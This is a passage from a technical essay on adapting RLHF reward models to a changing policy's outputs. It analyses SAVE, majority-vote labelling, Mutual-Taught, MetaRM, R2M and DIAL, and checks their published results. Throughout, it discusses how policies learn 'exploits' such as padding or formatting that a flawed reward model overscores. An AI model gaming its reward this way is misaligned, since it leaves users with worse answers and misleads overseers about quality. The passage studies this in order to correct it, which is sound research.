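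There are exceptions. If the policy can search the web or run programs, its outputs may include information from web pages or programs that the labels, the pretrained model and the prompts did not determine. Users also provide information when they write new prompts that complain about or correct earlier answers. Finally, the equation allows that the pretrained model may already contain enough knowledge of human preference to favour one of the tied functions.

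### Information that training has not used

The best reply to the information argument is that it ignores limits on computation. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) points out that Shannon's measure of information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. A message encrypted with a public key still determines the original text, so by Shannon's measure an eavesdropper who intercepts it has all the information in that text, even though in practice they can't read it.

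Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the observer is able to use:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in the set achieves when predicting *Y* from *X*, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest that any achieves without seeing *X*. The difference is the usable information. Unlike Shannon information, it can increase when the data is processed. For example, decrypting the message adds no Shannon information but makes the text usable.

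Unlabeled policy outputs can help in a similar way. In the length example, they showed that the five comparisons of long answers were the ones that now mattered, but they gave no information about what people prefer.

This reply works well for fit errors, but it does not help with a tie. Two tied reward functions assign the same probability to every label, so more computation on those labels cannot separate them. Any reason to prefer one has to come from the pretrained model or from an assumption.

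Ben-David and Urner prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that unlabeled data can still reduce the number of labels needed to adapt to a new distribution. The total number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under the very strong assumption that a small set of functions contains one that is exactly right on the new distribution. But in some settings, most of those examples can be unlabeled ones from the new distribution, and adaptation needs only as many labeled examples as an ordinary learning problem, which is a large saving when labels are expensive.

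Their assumptions include a limit on how much rarer any relevant group of new inputs can be in the labeled distribution than in the new one, so the labeled data must cover the new inputs to some extent. This condition fails in the example with four types of answer, because no labeled pair compares a good plain answer with a bad formatted one.

### Assumptions that break ties

Researchers who train classifiers on both labeled and unlabeled data often assume that inputs form clusters and that inputs in the same cluster have the same label. Unlabeled data then help because they show where the clusters are.

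Developers can use this assumption to choose between the quality and formatting functions. Suppose they examine the reward model's internal representations of a million policy outputs and find two dense groups with little between them. The labeled good formatted answers fall in one group and the labeled bad plain answers fall in the other, so the developers give everything in the first group a high score and everything in the second a low one. These scores match the quality function if the groups are good and bad answers, but they match the formatting function if the groups are formatted and plain answers, and the developers may not notice the difference.

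Unlabeled outputs may favor the wrong reward function. A reward model that learned to rely on formatting probably separates formatted from plain text clearly in its representations, but may separate good from bad answers much less clearly. The policy trained on its scores also produces many formatted but bad answers, which fill the space around the good formatted ones. Both effects make formatting look like the natural way to divide the outputs.

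The smoothness assumption, that similar inputs have similar labels, depends just as much on how similarity is measured. If it is measured by wording, a correct proof is much closer to a faulty copy with one sign changed than to a different correct proof.

Assumptions like these work in some fields. *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* notes that many alignment methods work in practice despite the impossibility theorems. Its experiments adjusted an image classifier so that the average and spread of its internal features on unlabeled test images matched those from training. This raised accuracy from 72.3% to 83.6% on small photographs damaged by noise, blur and similar effects. The method relies on such damage changing the features of most images in roughly the same way, and it can reduce accuracy when that is false.

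Noise and blur are therefore a favourable case, because engineers know in advance that neither changes what a photograph shows. Developers of a reward model would need to know something similar about the changes in the policy's outputs, for example that extra formatting doesn't affect quality. That knowledge alone would decide between the reward functions, and developers could write it into the training objective before the policy had produced any outputs.

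### Which way the causes run

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) gives a more general account, in which the expected benefit of unlabeled inputs depends on whether the inputs cause the labels or the labels cause the inputs.

In handwritten digit recognition, the label causes the input: a person's intention to write a 7 produces the marks on the page. Images of digits therefore tend to fall into groups that correspond to what people meant to write, and a large collection of unlabeled images can reveal those groups. Schölkopf and colleagues call this kind of prediction anticausal because the classifier infers a cause from its effect.

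In the opposite case, the input causes the label. Cells build proteins from messenger RNA, so predicting the protein from the RNA means predicting an effect from its cause. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that how often each cause occurs is independent of the mechanism that turns causes into effects. Under that assumption, knowing which RNA sequences are common tells us nothing about how cells translate them, so unlabeled inputs should not help. Schölkopf and colleagues compared this prediction with published results on benchmark datasets. Self-training, in which a classifier learns from its own labels for unlabeled inputs, did not help overall on datasets where the input causes the label, but it did help on several of the others.

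Human comparisons are a causal case because a person reads two responses before choosing, so the responses cause the judgement. The labeling rule is then independent of the distribution of responses, which makes covariate shift a reasonable assumption for reward models but also prevents unlabeled outputs from revealing the rule.

How often words and phrases appear in human-written text can carry information about what people like, because writers choose their words partly to suit their own preferences and those of their readers. The pretrained model may have learned some of this information, but a policy's outputs can't add any beyond what the pretrained model and the labels already contained.

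Unlabeled outputs can still carry some evidence of correctness. If a policy solves the same arithmetic problem 50 times, the correct attempts all reach the same number, while careless slips tend to produce different ones, so a large group of matching answers is some evidence that those answers are correct. This again depends on an assumption, here that the policy's mistakes are scattered. A policy that has learned a wrong method will reach the same wrong number almost every time, and training against a reward model that gives high scores to the wrong method makes this more likely.

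## What happens to a wrong judgement when a model labels the new outputs itself?

Self-training will mislabel some new policy outputs. The most damaging errors involve exploits, which are poor responses that the policy has learned to write because the reward model mistakenly scores them highly. Self-training can raise an exploit's score, lower it or barely change it, depending on how the method turns scores into labels.

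### Labels from the reward model's own average

Wang and colleagues' method, SAVE, gives the reward model a second output, the value anchor *V*, which depends only on the prompt and predicts the average score of the current policy's responses to it. To set up *V*, they freeze the reward model, draw 16 responses to each prompt and fit *V* to their mean score.

Policy training then repeats the following steps:

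1. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the reward model gives each response *y* a score *R*(*y*).
2. Responses that score at or above the anchor go into a set *C*, and the rest go into a set *L*. SAVE skips the prompt if either set is empty.
3. The reward model trains on a loss that pushes *C* above the anchor and *L* below it.
4. The anchor moves towards the new mean score, and the policy trains on the updated scores.

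The loss in the third step is the sum of two terms:

$$\ell_+ = -\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{y\in C}\log\frac{e^{R(y)}}{e^{V}+\sum_{y'\in C}e^{R(y')}}, \qquad \ell_- = -\log\frac{e^{V}}{e^{V}+\sum_{y\in L}e^{R(y)}}$$

The pseudo-label on a response is thus the sign of *R* − *V*, and the reward model computes both *R* and *V* itself. The procedure takes little extra time, adding three hours to a 26-hour run in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

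### An exploit above the anchor

To see what the loss does to an exploit, suppose training could change each response's score independently. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score of a response in *C* is the response's softmax share (its exponential divided by the sum in the denominator) minus 1/|*C*|. For a response in *L*, the gradient is just its share. Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its gradient.

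Suppose the anchor is 0 and the policy has written an exploit that scores 4, a good response that scores 1 and a poor response that scores −1.

| Response | Score | Softmax share | Gradient | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 4 | 0.94 | 0.94 − 0.50 = +0.44 | Score falls |
| Good response | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 − 0.50 = −0.45 | Score rises |
| Poor response | −1 | 0.27 | +0.27 | Score falls |

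The exploit's score falls and the good response's score rises, so the gap between them shrinks. But the gradients also approach each other and are equal at a tie, so with small steps the good response never overtakes the exploit. A tie would help, because the policy would no longer gain by replacing good responses with exploits. However, it would still gain by replacing poor responses with exploits.

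The loss narrows this gap only because both responses are above the anchor. It would also narrow the gap between an excellent response at 4 and a mediocre one at 1, where the gap was correct. Wang and colleagues give an example where narrowing is right. Asked for the topic of a passage, the policy answered "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", which scored 7.469 and 7.719 against an anchor of 5.375. Both answers are correct, and SAVE narrows the gap between their scores. A simpler method that trains the reward model to prefer the highest-scoring response in each group to the lowest would have widened the gap if it had paired these two.

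When an exploit is the only response above the anchor that SAVE uses, training does not lower its score. At a score of 4, its share is 0.98 and its gradient is 0.98 − 1, or −0.02, so training raises its score slightly. This can happen early in training because SAVE leaves out responses too close to the anchor. The minimum distance starts at about 1.1 points and reaches zero halfway through the run. For the first 12 steps of a 320-step run, it excludes a good response with a score of 1. During those steps, the exploit is the only positive example if another response is far enough below the anchor to keep the prompt in use.

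SAVE labels a good response as bad if it scores below the anchor, and training then makes the reward model more confident in that wrong label. At a score of −1, the good response has the same gradient as the poor response in the table, so its score falls just as fast.

### The anchor rises with the exploit

The anchor follows the policy's average score, so a good response can end up below the anchor even if its own score doesn't change. Suppose that 10% of the policy's outputs are exploits that score 4, 25% are good responses that score 1, and 65% are poor responses that score −1. The average is 0, as in the table. Policy training then replaces some of the poor responses with exploits. Once exploits exceed 30% of outputs, the average exceeds 1, and an up-to-date anchor puts the good responses in *L*.

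At 50% exploits, the anchor reaches 2. In a group with one response of each kind, the exploit now has a gradient of −0.12, so its score rises, while the good response has a gradient of +0.26, so its score falls. The loss therefore widens the gap between their scores, which it had been narrowing.

The outcome therefore depends on whether the reward model closes the gap before the policy learns to use the exploit. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the policy's learning rate was 20 times the reward model's. Learning rates aren't directly comparable across networks, but this difference doesn't suggest that the reward model would close the gap first.

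### Shared parameters

A real reward model can't change one score at a time, because each update changes weights that affect the scores of many responses. The scores of similar responses tend to move together.

This can correct an exploit. Suppose the exploit and the good response are tied at 2.5, with the anchor still at 0. Both have a gradient of −0.02, so they rise together very slowly. Suppose also that *L* contains three poor responses at −1 that resemble the exploit, for instance because they use the same padding. Each has a gradient of 0.17. If the exploit's score moves half as far as each of theirs, together they add a downward push of 0.26 to it, which outweighs the upward push of 0.02. The exploit then falls below the good response, which is the correct order.

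It can equally do harm. If the good response and the three poor ones are all in plain text, the poor ones pull the good one down. A reward model that has wrongly learned to reward formatting produces this pattern, placing formatted responses above the anchor and plain ones below it. Training on those labels strengthens its preference for formatting.

Similarity thus helps when the reward model already gives low scores to most responses that resemble the exploit, a condition SAVE does not check.

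### What the theory assumes about true error

Wang and colleagues offer a theoretical argument that policy training supplies useful examples for SAVE. They write the reward model's score as the true reward plus an error ε, and prove in their Lemma 1 that a step of policy training also increases the objective that the reward model is trying to minimize. The policy thereby searches for responses that are hard for the reward model. The lemma needs three conditions:

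- The policy step increases the average of ε² over the policy's responses.
- When this average increases, the self-training loss increases at least in proportion.
- The change in the KL penalty is too small to cancel the increase.

The first condition describes overoptimization and is plausible. The argument depends mostly on the second, which assumes that the loss responds to true error. But the loss contains only the reward model's scores and its anchor, so it would be the same if people actually liked the exploit.

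The second condition can fail in simple cases. Suppose one response in a group scores above an anchor of 0. If it is a good response with a score of 1, the term ℓ₊ is 0.31. If the policy replaces it with an exploit that scores 4, the true error goes up, but ℓ₊ drops to 0.02 because it shrinks as the score rises, whether or not the score is correct.

Even when all three conditions hold, the lemma covers only the policy's step and does not establish whether the reward model's next update reduces its true error. Another result shows that the alternating updates approximate a minimax game, in which the policy raises the loss and the reward model lowers it. But the reward model can also lower the loss by reducing the score of a good response that lies below the anchor.

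### Results on benchmarks

Wang and colleagues started from a reward model with about 3 billion parameters and tested it on six benchmarks of ranking accuracy. The table shows the average across all six and the score on one of them, PPE Preference, which measures agreement with human preferences.

| Reward model | Average | PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 76.0 | 68.4 |
| More training on existing preference data | 76.4 | 68.5 |
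| SAVE, Qwen2.5 3B policy | 76.7 | 67.5 |
| The same with the policy frozen | 76.4 | 67.9 |
| SAVE, Qwen3 4B policy | 77.3 | 68.6 |
| The same with the policy frozen | 76.5 | 67.8 |

The best result is a gain of 1.3 points, but more training on existing data would have provided 0.4 of that. With the weaker policy, SAVE gained 0.7 points on average but lost 0.9 on PPE Preference. These differences are small compared with the effect of incidental choices. For example, replacing the reinforcement-learning algorithm lowered the average with the stronger policy from 77.3 to 76.8 or 76.5.

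In the rows with a frozen policy, SAVE still achieved more than half of its gain with the weaker policy and more than a third with the stronger one. A frozen policy does not drift, so this part of the gain cannot come from following a shifting policy. The pattern is clearest on RM-Bench, which tests robustness to stylistic bias. SAVE raised accuracy there from 80.0 to 82.3 with the stronger policy, and to 82.0 with the same policy frozen. This is some evidence that SAVE reduces reliance on style, but hardly any of the improvement required new kinds of output.

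SAVE is also sensitive to how it computes the anchor. When Wang and colleagues used the exact mean of each group instead of the learned prediction, the average fell to 69.0 with the weaker policy and 68.6 with the stronger. This is surprising because the learned anchor is trained to predict that mean. The exact mean may do worse because some responses always fall below it, so SAVE labels some as bad even in a group of uniformly good responses. A learned anchor can fall below all of them, in which case SAVE skips the prompt.

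None of the six benchmarks directly tests what happens to exploits. They are fixed collections of responses that cover general preferences, correctness, style and difficult judgements. An exploit that a policy found against this particular reward model would appear in them only by chance. A reward model could therefore gain a point on average across the benchmarks while scoring its own policy's exploits higher than before.

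Policy training gives more direct evidence of whether SAVE corrects errors in the reward model. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, the Qwen3 policy won 31.9% of comparisons before training, 30.2% after training against the unchanged reward model and 33.5% after training with SAVE. A fresh policy trained against the finished SAVE reward model won 33.9%. These results are consistent with SAVE having removed some exploitable errors. But a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, judged the comparisons, and the results would look the same if the adapted reward model had moved closer to that judge's preferences. Wang and colleagues say that studies with human judges would give stronger evidence.

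### Labels from the majority

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* uses agreement among responses instead of an anchor. Its method for generating synthetic preferences, RLP-SPG, draws ten responses to each prompt from the trained policy and groups those that mean the same thing, using a separate language model to check whether each response implies the other. If the largest group contains at least half of the responses, the method prefers the member of that group with the highest reward model score over a random response from outside the group. It then retrains the reward model on these pairs together with the human comparisons, and trains a new policy against it.

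Unlike SAVE, this method can reverse a wrong judgement. Suppose the policy's responses to a prompt have only two meanings, one right and one wrong, and the reward model prefers the wrong one. If each response independently has a 30% chance of being wrong, the right meaning has a majority in 85% of groups of ten and the wrong one in 5%, with the rest tied. Most pseudo-labels will then correctly contradict the reward model. But once training the policy against this reward model has raised the share of wrong responses to 70%, the wrong meaning has the majority in 85% of groups, so most pseudo-labels will reinforce the mistake.

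Majority voting also doesn't correct the reward model's errors in choosing between answers with the same meaning, such as a plain answer and a padded version of it. Both belong to the same group, and the reward model picks the preferred example by score, so a model that favours padding will pick the padded version. The preferred responses in the paper averaged 510 characters and the rejected ones 449. The longer responses may have been more thorough, but a reward model that favoured length would produce the same difference.

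The paper compares several ways of choosing the preferred response. It checks the labels against AlpacaFarm's simulated annotator, which uses commercial language models, and measures how often the resulting policy beats an older OpenAI model. The policy won 46.8% of comparisons when the reward model was not retrained.

| How the method chose the preferred response | Agreement with the annotator | Policy's win rate |
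|---|---|---|
| The policy judged a pair | 52% | 46.0% |
| The reward model ranked a pair | 56% | 48.9% |
| Largest group, all prompts | 55% | 48.7% |
| Largest group, if at least half of the responses | 59% | 50.2% |

Without the requirement for a clear majority, group labels were no more accurate than the reward model's own ranking. The improvement to 59% came from leaving out prompts where the responses disagreed. Accepted prompts included requests for synonyms of "tenacious" and an explanation of why the sky is blue, while rejected ones included requests for a short biography and a five-word description of one's day. The method therefore adds labels mostly to prompts with a single right answer rather than those where the choice depends on taste.

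Labels that are right 59% of the time can still be useful if the mistakes are random. A reward model that can't predict which labels are wrong will fit the average label, which favors the better output. If the mistakes correlate with a feature of the outputs, such as length, the reward model can learn that feature instead.

The reported gains are modest. In tests with human judges on 805 prompts, the win rate rose from 55.1% with ordinary PPO to 57.4% with RLP-SPG. The sampling error on each figure is about 1.7 points, so the 2.3-point difference could be chance. On two smaller benchmarks, the gain was 3 points on 100 prompts and 5 points on 80, which is about three or four prompts on each. The win rate rose on all three, which is somewhat more persuasive than any single result.

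Ackermann and colleagues did not reproduce the gain when they reran the method. With a 1-billion-parameter policy, RLP-SPG won 57.1% of comparisons on summaries and PPO won 62.9%. With a Qwen policy, RLP-SPG also did worse than PPO, at 72.8% against 80.5% on summaries and 60.8% against 66.1% on chat. It did better than PPO only on chat with the smaller policy, at 23.6% against 21.3%.

The rerun is weaker evidence than it looks. The 57.1% is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 9.7 points, and the other comparisons are single runs. On summaries, PPO trained on 300,000 samples and RLP-SPG on 200,000. Ackermann and colleagues wrote their own implementation, which accepted groups of four out of ten responses, used a larger model to compare meanings, and drew the preferred response from the largest group instead of choosing the one with the highest score. The variation between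 runs still suggests that the quality of majority labels depends heavily on what the policy happens to produce.

### Treating newer outputs as better

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, train a policy on responses ranked by the reward model, then generate responses to the same prompts with the old and new policies. For each prompt, they label the new policy's response as preferred and train the reward model on the pair.

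Most of these labels are right if policy training has improved the responses on average. But if it has taught the policy an exploit, the labels prefer the new policy's exploit to the old policy's good response. When the reward model scores the exploit 4 and the good response 1, the Bradley–Terry gradient is 0.05 on each score. Training therefore raises the exploit's score and lowers the good response's, though only slightly, because the reward model already scores the exploit higher. SAVE would have narrowed the gap between the two scores.

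The method's safeguards do not catch this case. One discards a pair if the reward model scores the old response higher by more than a standard deviation, but a new response that exploits the reward model scores higher than the old one, so the pair passes. Another stops the process if too few of the new policy's responses beat the old policy's, but the reward model's scores determine which response wins, so overoptimization raises the win rate. Shi and colleagues do warn that too many iterations may cause overoptimization.

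On RewardBench, one of the benchmarks used for SAVE, the reward model's average rose from 84.7 to 87.0 over two iterations. All of the net gain came from reasoning, which rose from 86.4 to 95.7. The safety score ended unchanged, and a gain of 1.2 points on difficult chat prompts offset a loss of 1.2 on ordinary ones. Accuracy in all three of these categories had fallen after the first iteration. Shi and colleagues explain that self-training helped reasoning most because the policy was already stronger there, so its new responses made better training data, while its weaker responses in the other categories made worse data.

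The adapted reward model also helped a Mistral policy that had played no part in its training. On a chat benchmark that adjusts for length, the policy won 46.8% of comparisons when trained with the adapted model and 42.0% when trained with the original. This makes it less likely that the adapted model had learned only the quirks of one policy, although many policies may be able to exploit the same flaws in a reward model.

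Like these methods, *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement*, by Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025), retrains reward models on policy outputs, but its new labels come from GPT-4 or human annotators rather than the reward model. It selects about a quarter of the outputs, choosing those on which several reward models disagree and which have a large influence on policy training. GPT-4 or the annotators then score these outputs from 1 to 5. This can correct a wrong judgement if the selection includes the output that was misjudged.

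### When self-training can correct errors

*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives a theory of when a classifier trained on partly wrong labels ends up more accurate than those labels. Put simply, self-training corrects an example's wrong label if most of the neighbouring examples are labeled correctly.

Two inputs are neighbours if small changes that preserve the correct label could make them identical. The theory assumes that neighbours almost always have the same correct label. It also assumes expansion, which means that any small group of inputs in a class has a neighbourhood at least *c* times as large as the group, with *c* above 3. Fewer than a third of the inputs in each class may have wrong pseudo-labels. A new classifier is then trained to fit the pseudo-labels while giving neighbours the same label. Reproducing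 a small cluster of mistakes would require labelling those inputs differently from the larger group around them, so the classifier corrects the mistakes instead.

If neighbours never differ in their correct labels, and *c* is no larger than one divided by the share of wrong pseudo-labels in the worst class, the new error rate is at most

$$\frac{2}{c-1} \times \text{error rate of the pseudo-labels}$$

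If 10% of the pseudo-labels are wrong and *c* = 5, the new classifier's error rate is at most 5%. At *c* = 3, the factor is 1, so the bound guarantees no improvement over the pseudo-labels.

A reward model's input is a pair of responses, and the label is which one is better. Suppose the model overrates a poor response because of one odd phrase. Most rewordings lack the phrase and receive low scores, so the neighbouring pairs, which contain those rewordings, are labelled correctly. Training the model to label neighbouring pairs the same way would then correct the original mistake. If the model overrates all formatted responses, rewording keeps the formatting, so the neighbouring pairs are labelled wrongly too. The mistakes form an isolated group with no correct majority around it, which violates the expansion condition.

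Developers could connect that group to others by treating a formatted response and its plain version as neighbours, but this again assumes that formatting does not affect quality. The reward model would also have to rank most of the plain versions correctly.

SAVE and Mutual-Taught have no loss term that makes the network score similar responses similarly. They rely on its tendency to do so anyway. RLP-SPG comes closer to enforcing agreement because it groups responses by meaning and favours the majority, but this also groups responses that share the same mistake.

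Policy training can make exploits more common, which makes it harder to keep the share of wrong labels below a third. Suppose a fraction *e* of the policy's outputs are exploits and the rest are good, and the reward model is wrong exactly when it compares an exploit with a good response. A random pair of outputs is then mislabeled with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). This is 10% when exploits make up about 5% of outputs, and it passes a third at about 21%. Self-training therefore has its best chance of correcting an exploit before the policy has learned to use it often.

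## Does aligning the reward model's representations to policy outputs help?

Self-training assigns labels to new outputs, and those labels may be wrong. Another family of methods leaves the outputs unlabeled and uses them to change how the reward model represents text. A representation is the list of numbers, called features, that a network computes from a prompt and a response. The reward model's last layer, the scoring head, turns these features into a score.

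In most of these methods, the old comparisons still determine which features the scoring head rewards, and the policy outputs influence only the features themselves. The two-world proof showed that unlabeled outputs can't determine how features relate to human preference, so each method has to assume something about that relationship.

### Spreading out the scores

*MetaRM* tackles scores that bunch together. Its researchers sampled two responses to each of 1,000 prompts at different stages of policy training and found that the variance of the score differences fell. For *k* responses $s_1, \dots, s_k$ to one prompt, they measure the spread of the scores by

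$$J(\theta) = \frac{2}{k^2} \sum_{i<j} \sigma\big(|r_\theta(x,s_i) - r_\theta(x,s_j)|\big)$$

Each training update has two steps:

1. Move a temporary copy of the reward model's parameters in the direction that raises *J* on the policy's outputs.
2. Compute the gradient of the ordinary preference loss on old comparisons at these temporary parameters, and apply it to the original parameters.

*J* uses absolute differences, so it measures how far apart two scores are but not which should be higher. If an exploit scores 4 and a good response scores 1, the pair contributes σ(3), the same as if the scores were swapped. Raising *J* widens the gap whichever response scores higher, so here the exploit's lead grows. Only the old comparisons can correct the ranking, and they may contain nothing like the exploit.

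Bunched scores are not always a fault either. Wolf and colleagues found that the outputs of overoptimized policies become very uniform, and an accurate reward model should give similar responses similar scores.

The second step protects the fit to the old comparisons, but it makes the effect on spread hard to predict. According to the paper, the comparisons that most influence the update are those where fitting the label and spreading the scores pull in the same direction. For a linear reward model, the opposite is true. For example, if the winner leads by 1 point in each of two comparisons, each has a gradient of 0.27. If the temporary step widens one lead to 1.5 and narrows the other to 0.5, the gradients become 0.18 and 0.38, so the comparison whose lead narrowed has more influence on the update. The researchers do report a wider spread after training, using score differences rescaled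 to lie between 0 and 1, and similar accuracy on old held-out comparisons.

They then alternated between adapting the reward model and training the policy, without collecting new labels. The table shows how often human judges preferred the policy's response to the starting model's on 100 prompts. The remaining comparisons were ties or losses.

| Task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
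|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless dialogue | 48% | 63% | 72% | 68% | – |
| Helpful dialogue | 44% | 65% | 69% | 65% | – |
| Summaries | 54% | 57% | 63% | 77% | 69% |

With only 100 prompts, each final drop could be due to chance, but there was a drop on all three tasks, and the pattern was the same with GPT-4 as judge. In the fourth round of dialogue training, the reward kept rising while response quality fell, as happens in overoptimization. The paper concedes that the reward may not be entirely reliable by then.

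MetaRM's best round beat ordinary PPO on every task, winning 54% to 67% of human comparisons and losing 5% to 27%. But MetaRM had three or four rounds of policy training, compared with one for PPO. Retraining the reward model on the old labels between rounds, without the temporary step, might have produced some of the same gain.

### Treating two responses as two views

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, the source of the majority-vote labels described earlier, also proposes RLP-UML, a method based on representations. The method borrows an idea from image recognition. Two crops of one photograph usually show the same object, so a network trained to keep only what they have in common learns to ignore the cropping.

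RLP-UML applies this to text by drawing two responses to the same prompt and assuming that they share all the information relevant to the task. It describes the features of each response, $z_1$ and $z_2$, by a normal distribution and adds the following term to the preference loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_M = -I(z_1; z_2) + D_{\text{SKL}}\big(p(z \mid v_1)\,\|\,p(z \mid v_2)\big)$$

Here $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two responses, each paired with the prompt. Minimizing the first part makes each response's features informative about the other's. The second part is a KL divergence averaged over both directions, and minimizing it makes the two sets of features similar.

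This assumption conflicts with the purpose of a reward model, which is to learn from human comparisons whether one response to a prompt is better than another. If training reduced the second part to zero for every pair, the scoring head would have no basis for scoring one response above the other. The Bradley–Terry model would then give each response a 50% chance of winning, with a loss of 0.69.

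The preference loss prevents this on the labeled pairs, so the features will probably keep the differences that help predict the old comparisons and lose some of the others. A difference that matters to people but rarely came up in those comparisons is especially likely to be lost. Two paraphrases of one response would fit the assumption much better than two independent responses.

The measured effect is small. On AlpacaFarm's 805 prompts, simulated annotators preferred the RLP-UML policy's answer to a reference answer 49.1% of the time, compared with 46.8% for the PPO policy's answer. With human judges, the rates were 56.5% for RLP-UML and 55.1% for PPO. With this many prompts, either gain could be due to chance.

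The same paper tested a version without the second part of the loss, which reached 48.1%, one point below the full version's 49.1%. Making the two responses look alike therefore accounts for at most one point of the gain. The paper's example of a better answer replaces PPO's paragraph about what to keep in different clothes drawers with a bulleted list, in which one bullet names sweaters twice.

### Borrowing the policy's internal states

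The policy computes features too, and they change as it trains. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that gives the reward model access to these features. For each prompt and response, an attention layer combines the policy's last-layer features (its hidden states) with the reward model's own. The policy's features have little influence at the start of a run and more as training proceeds. After every policy update, R2M retrains only the attention layer and the reward model's scoring head.

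R2M creates its own training pairs by labeling the highest-scoring response in each group as better than the lowest-scoring one, so an exploit that scores highest becomes a positive example. A second loss term widens the score gaps within the group. Any correction would therefore have to come from the hidden states.

R2M thus assumes that the policy's hidden states contain information about preference that the reward model lacks. That is possible, especially when the two come from different pretrained models. Huang and colleagues found that responses with the same preference label had more similar hidden states than responses with different labels, especially in the deeper layers. But responses with more similar hidden states also received more similar scores from the reward model. A policy that has learned an exploit may represent it much like a good response, because training rewarded both.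 R2M also relies on the hidden states most heavily late in training.

The paper's theorem doesn't settle whether this alignment helps. It multiplies one part of a bound on the reward model's error by √(1 − γ), where γ measures how closely the combined features point in the same direction as the ideal features for the response people truly prefer. A positive γ improves the bound, but developers can't measure γ without knowing what people prefer.

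Huang and colleagues compared R2M with several alternatives, all using the reinforcement-learning algorithm GRPO. The table shows length-adjusted win rates against reference answers on AlpacaEval 2.

| Reward model | Qwen2.5 3B policy | Llama 3 8B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 22.7% | 29.5% |
| More training on existing preference data | 22.9% | 31.5% |
| Scoring head retrained on its own labels | 23.5% | 32.0% |
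| R2M | 25.8% | 35.6% |

R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out preference data from 72.3% to 77.4% with the Qwen policy and 78.6% with the Llama policy. The labels it generates itself probably aren't the main cause, because when Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs of highest- and lowest-scoring responses without hidden states, its average across six benchmarks stayed at 76.0 with one policy and rose only to 76.1 with another.

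When Huang and colleagues replaced the hidden states with random noise, using a different reinforcement-learning algorithm, the Llama policy's win rate fell from 34.5% with R2M to 25.4%, below the 28.4% for the unchanged reward model. So the hidden states contain something more useful than noise, but the comparison doesn't establish that the gain comes from tracking the policy as it changes. Hidden states from the frozen starting policy would be a better control, because they add the same kind of features without that tracking.

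The gains were smaller when Wang and colleagues reran R2M as a baseline for their own method, SAVE.

| Policy and reward model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, unchanged | 16.31% | 24.41% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, R2M | 17.45% | 21.05% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3 4B, unchanged | 51.68% | 59.81% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3 4B, R2M | 52.00% | 62.26% | 32.6% |

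With the 3-billion-parameter policy, which both papers used, the length-controlled gain fell from 3.1 points to 1.1, and the other two measures got worse. The rerun used a smaller reward model and different judge and reference models, and it came from researchers with a competing method. Ordinary GRPO also raised the length-controlled rate by only about one point in the rerun, compared with seven in the original. The rerun suggests that R2M's benefit depends heavily on the setting, though it doesn't refute the original result.

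### Making judged and unjudged responses look alike

DIAL, Wu and Choudhury's method, is meant to give old and new responses the same distribution of features. It assumes that a scoring head trained on the old features will then work on the new ones too.

DIAL adds a second output to the reward model, the critic, which learns to give high values to the features of labeled responses and low values to those of unlabeled ones. A penalty limits how steeply the critic's values can change, so the gap between its average values for the two groups approximates the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that one group's features would have to move to match the other's. DIAL trains the network to reduce this gap while also fitting the old comparisons.

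Wu and Choudhury justify this with a bound. Let $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ be the average probabilities that the reward model gives to the wrong choice on old and new pairs, and let *K* be the most that its score can change per unit of distance between inputs. Then, according to their theorem,

$$\varepsilon_T \le \varepsilon_S + \frac{K}{2}\, W_1(\mu_S, \mu_T)$$

where $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance between the old and new responses with their prompts. The theorem places no condition on the true reward, and without one the bound can fail. Suppose each response is a point on a line and the reward model scores it at 10 times its position. People compared responses at 0 and 1 and preferred the one at 1, so $\varepsilon_S$ is nearly zero. The policy writes responses at 0.01 and 0.99, and people prefer the one at 0.01. The distance is 0.01 and *K* is 10, so the bound allows an error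 of about 0.05. The actual error is over 0.999.

The proof assumes that people rank nearby responses in the same way. Also, $W_1$ in the theorem is a distance between inputs, but DIAL reduces a distance between features. Training can make the features arbitrarily similar without changing the responses.

Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL during policy training on XSTest, a set of requests that sound harmful but are sometimes innocent, such as how to kill a Python process. The true reward was the policy's accuracy in deciding whether to comply or refuse, as judged by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy with PPO for 20 epochs on 227 prompts. After each epoch, they sampled one response per prompt and adapted the reward model to these responses.

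Over three runs, the policy improved faster and did better on held-out prompts than it did with a frozen reward model. But the frozen model received no further training, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of matching features from the effect of more training on the old preferences. Extra training is a less likely explanation because the initial reward model had already converged. The true reward also depends only on whether the policy complies or refuses, so it wouldn't penalize a policy that learned to pad its answers.

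### When a perfect match hides a wrong answer

*On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao et al., 2019) gives an example in which matching the representations of old and new inputs makes a solvable problem impossible. The old inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 0 and the new ones from 1 to 2. The correct label is 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 and 0 elsewhere, so a single rule labels both sets correctly.

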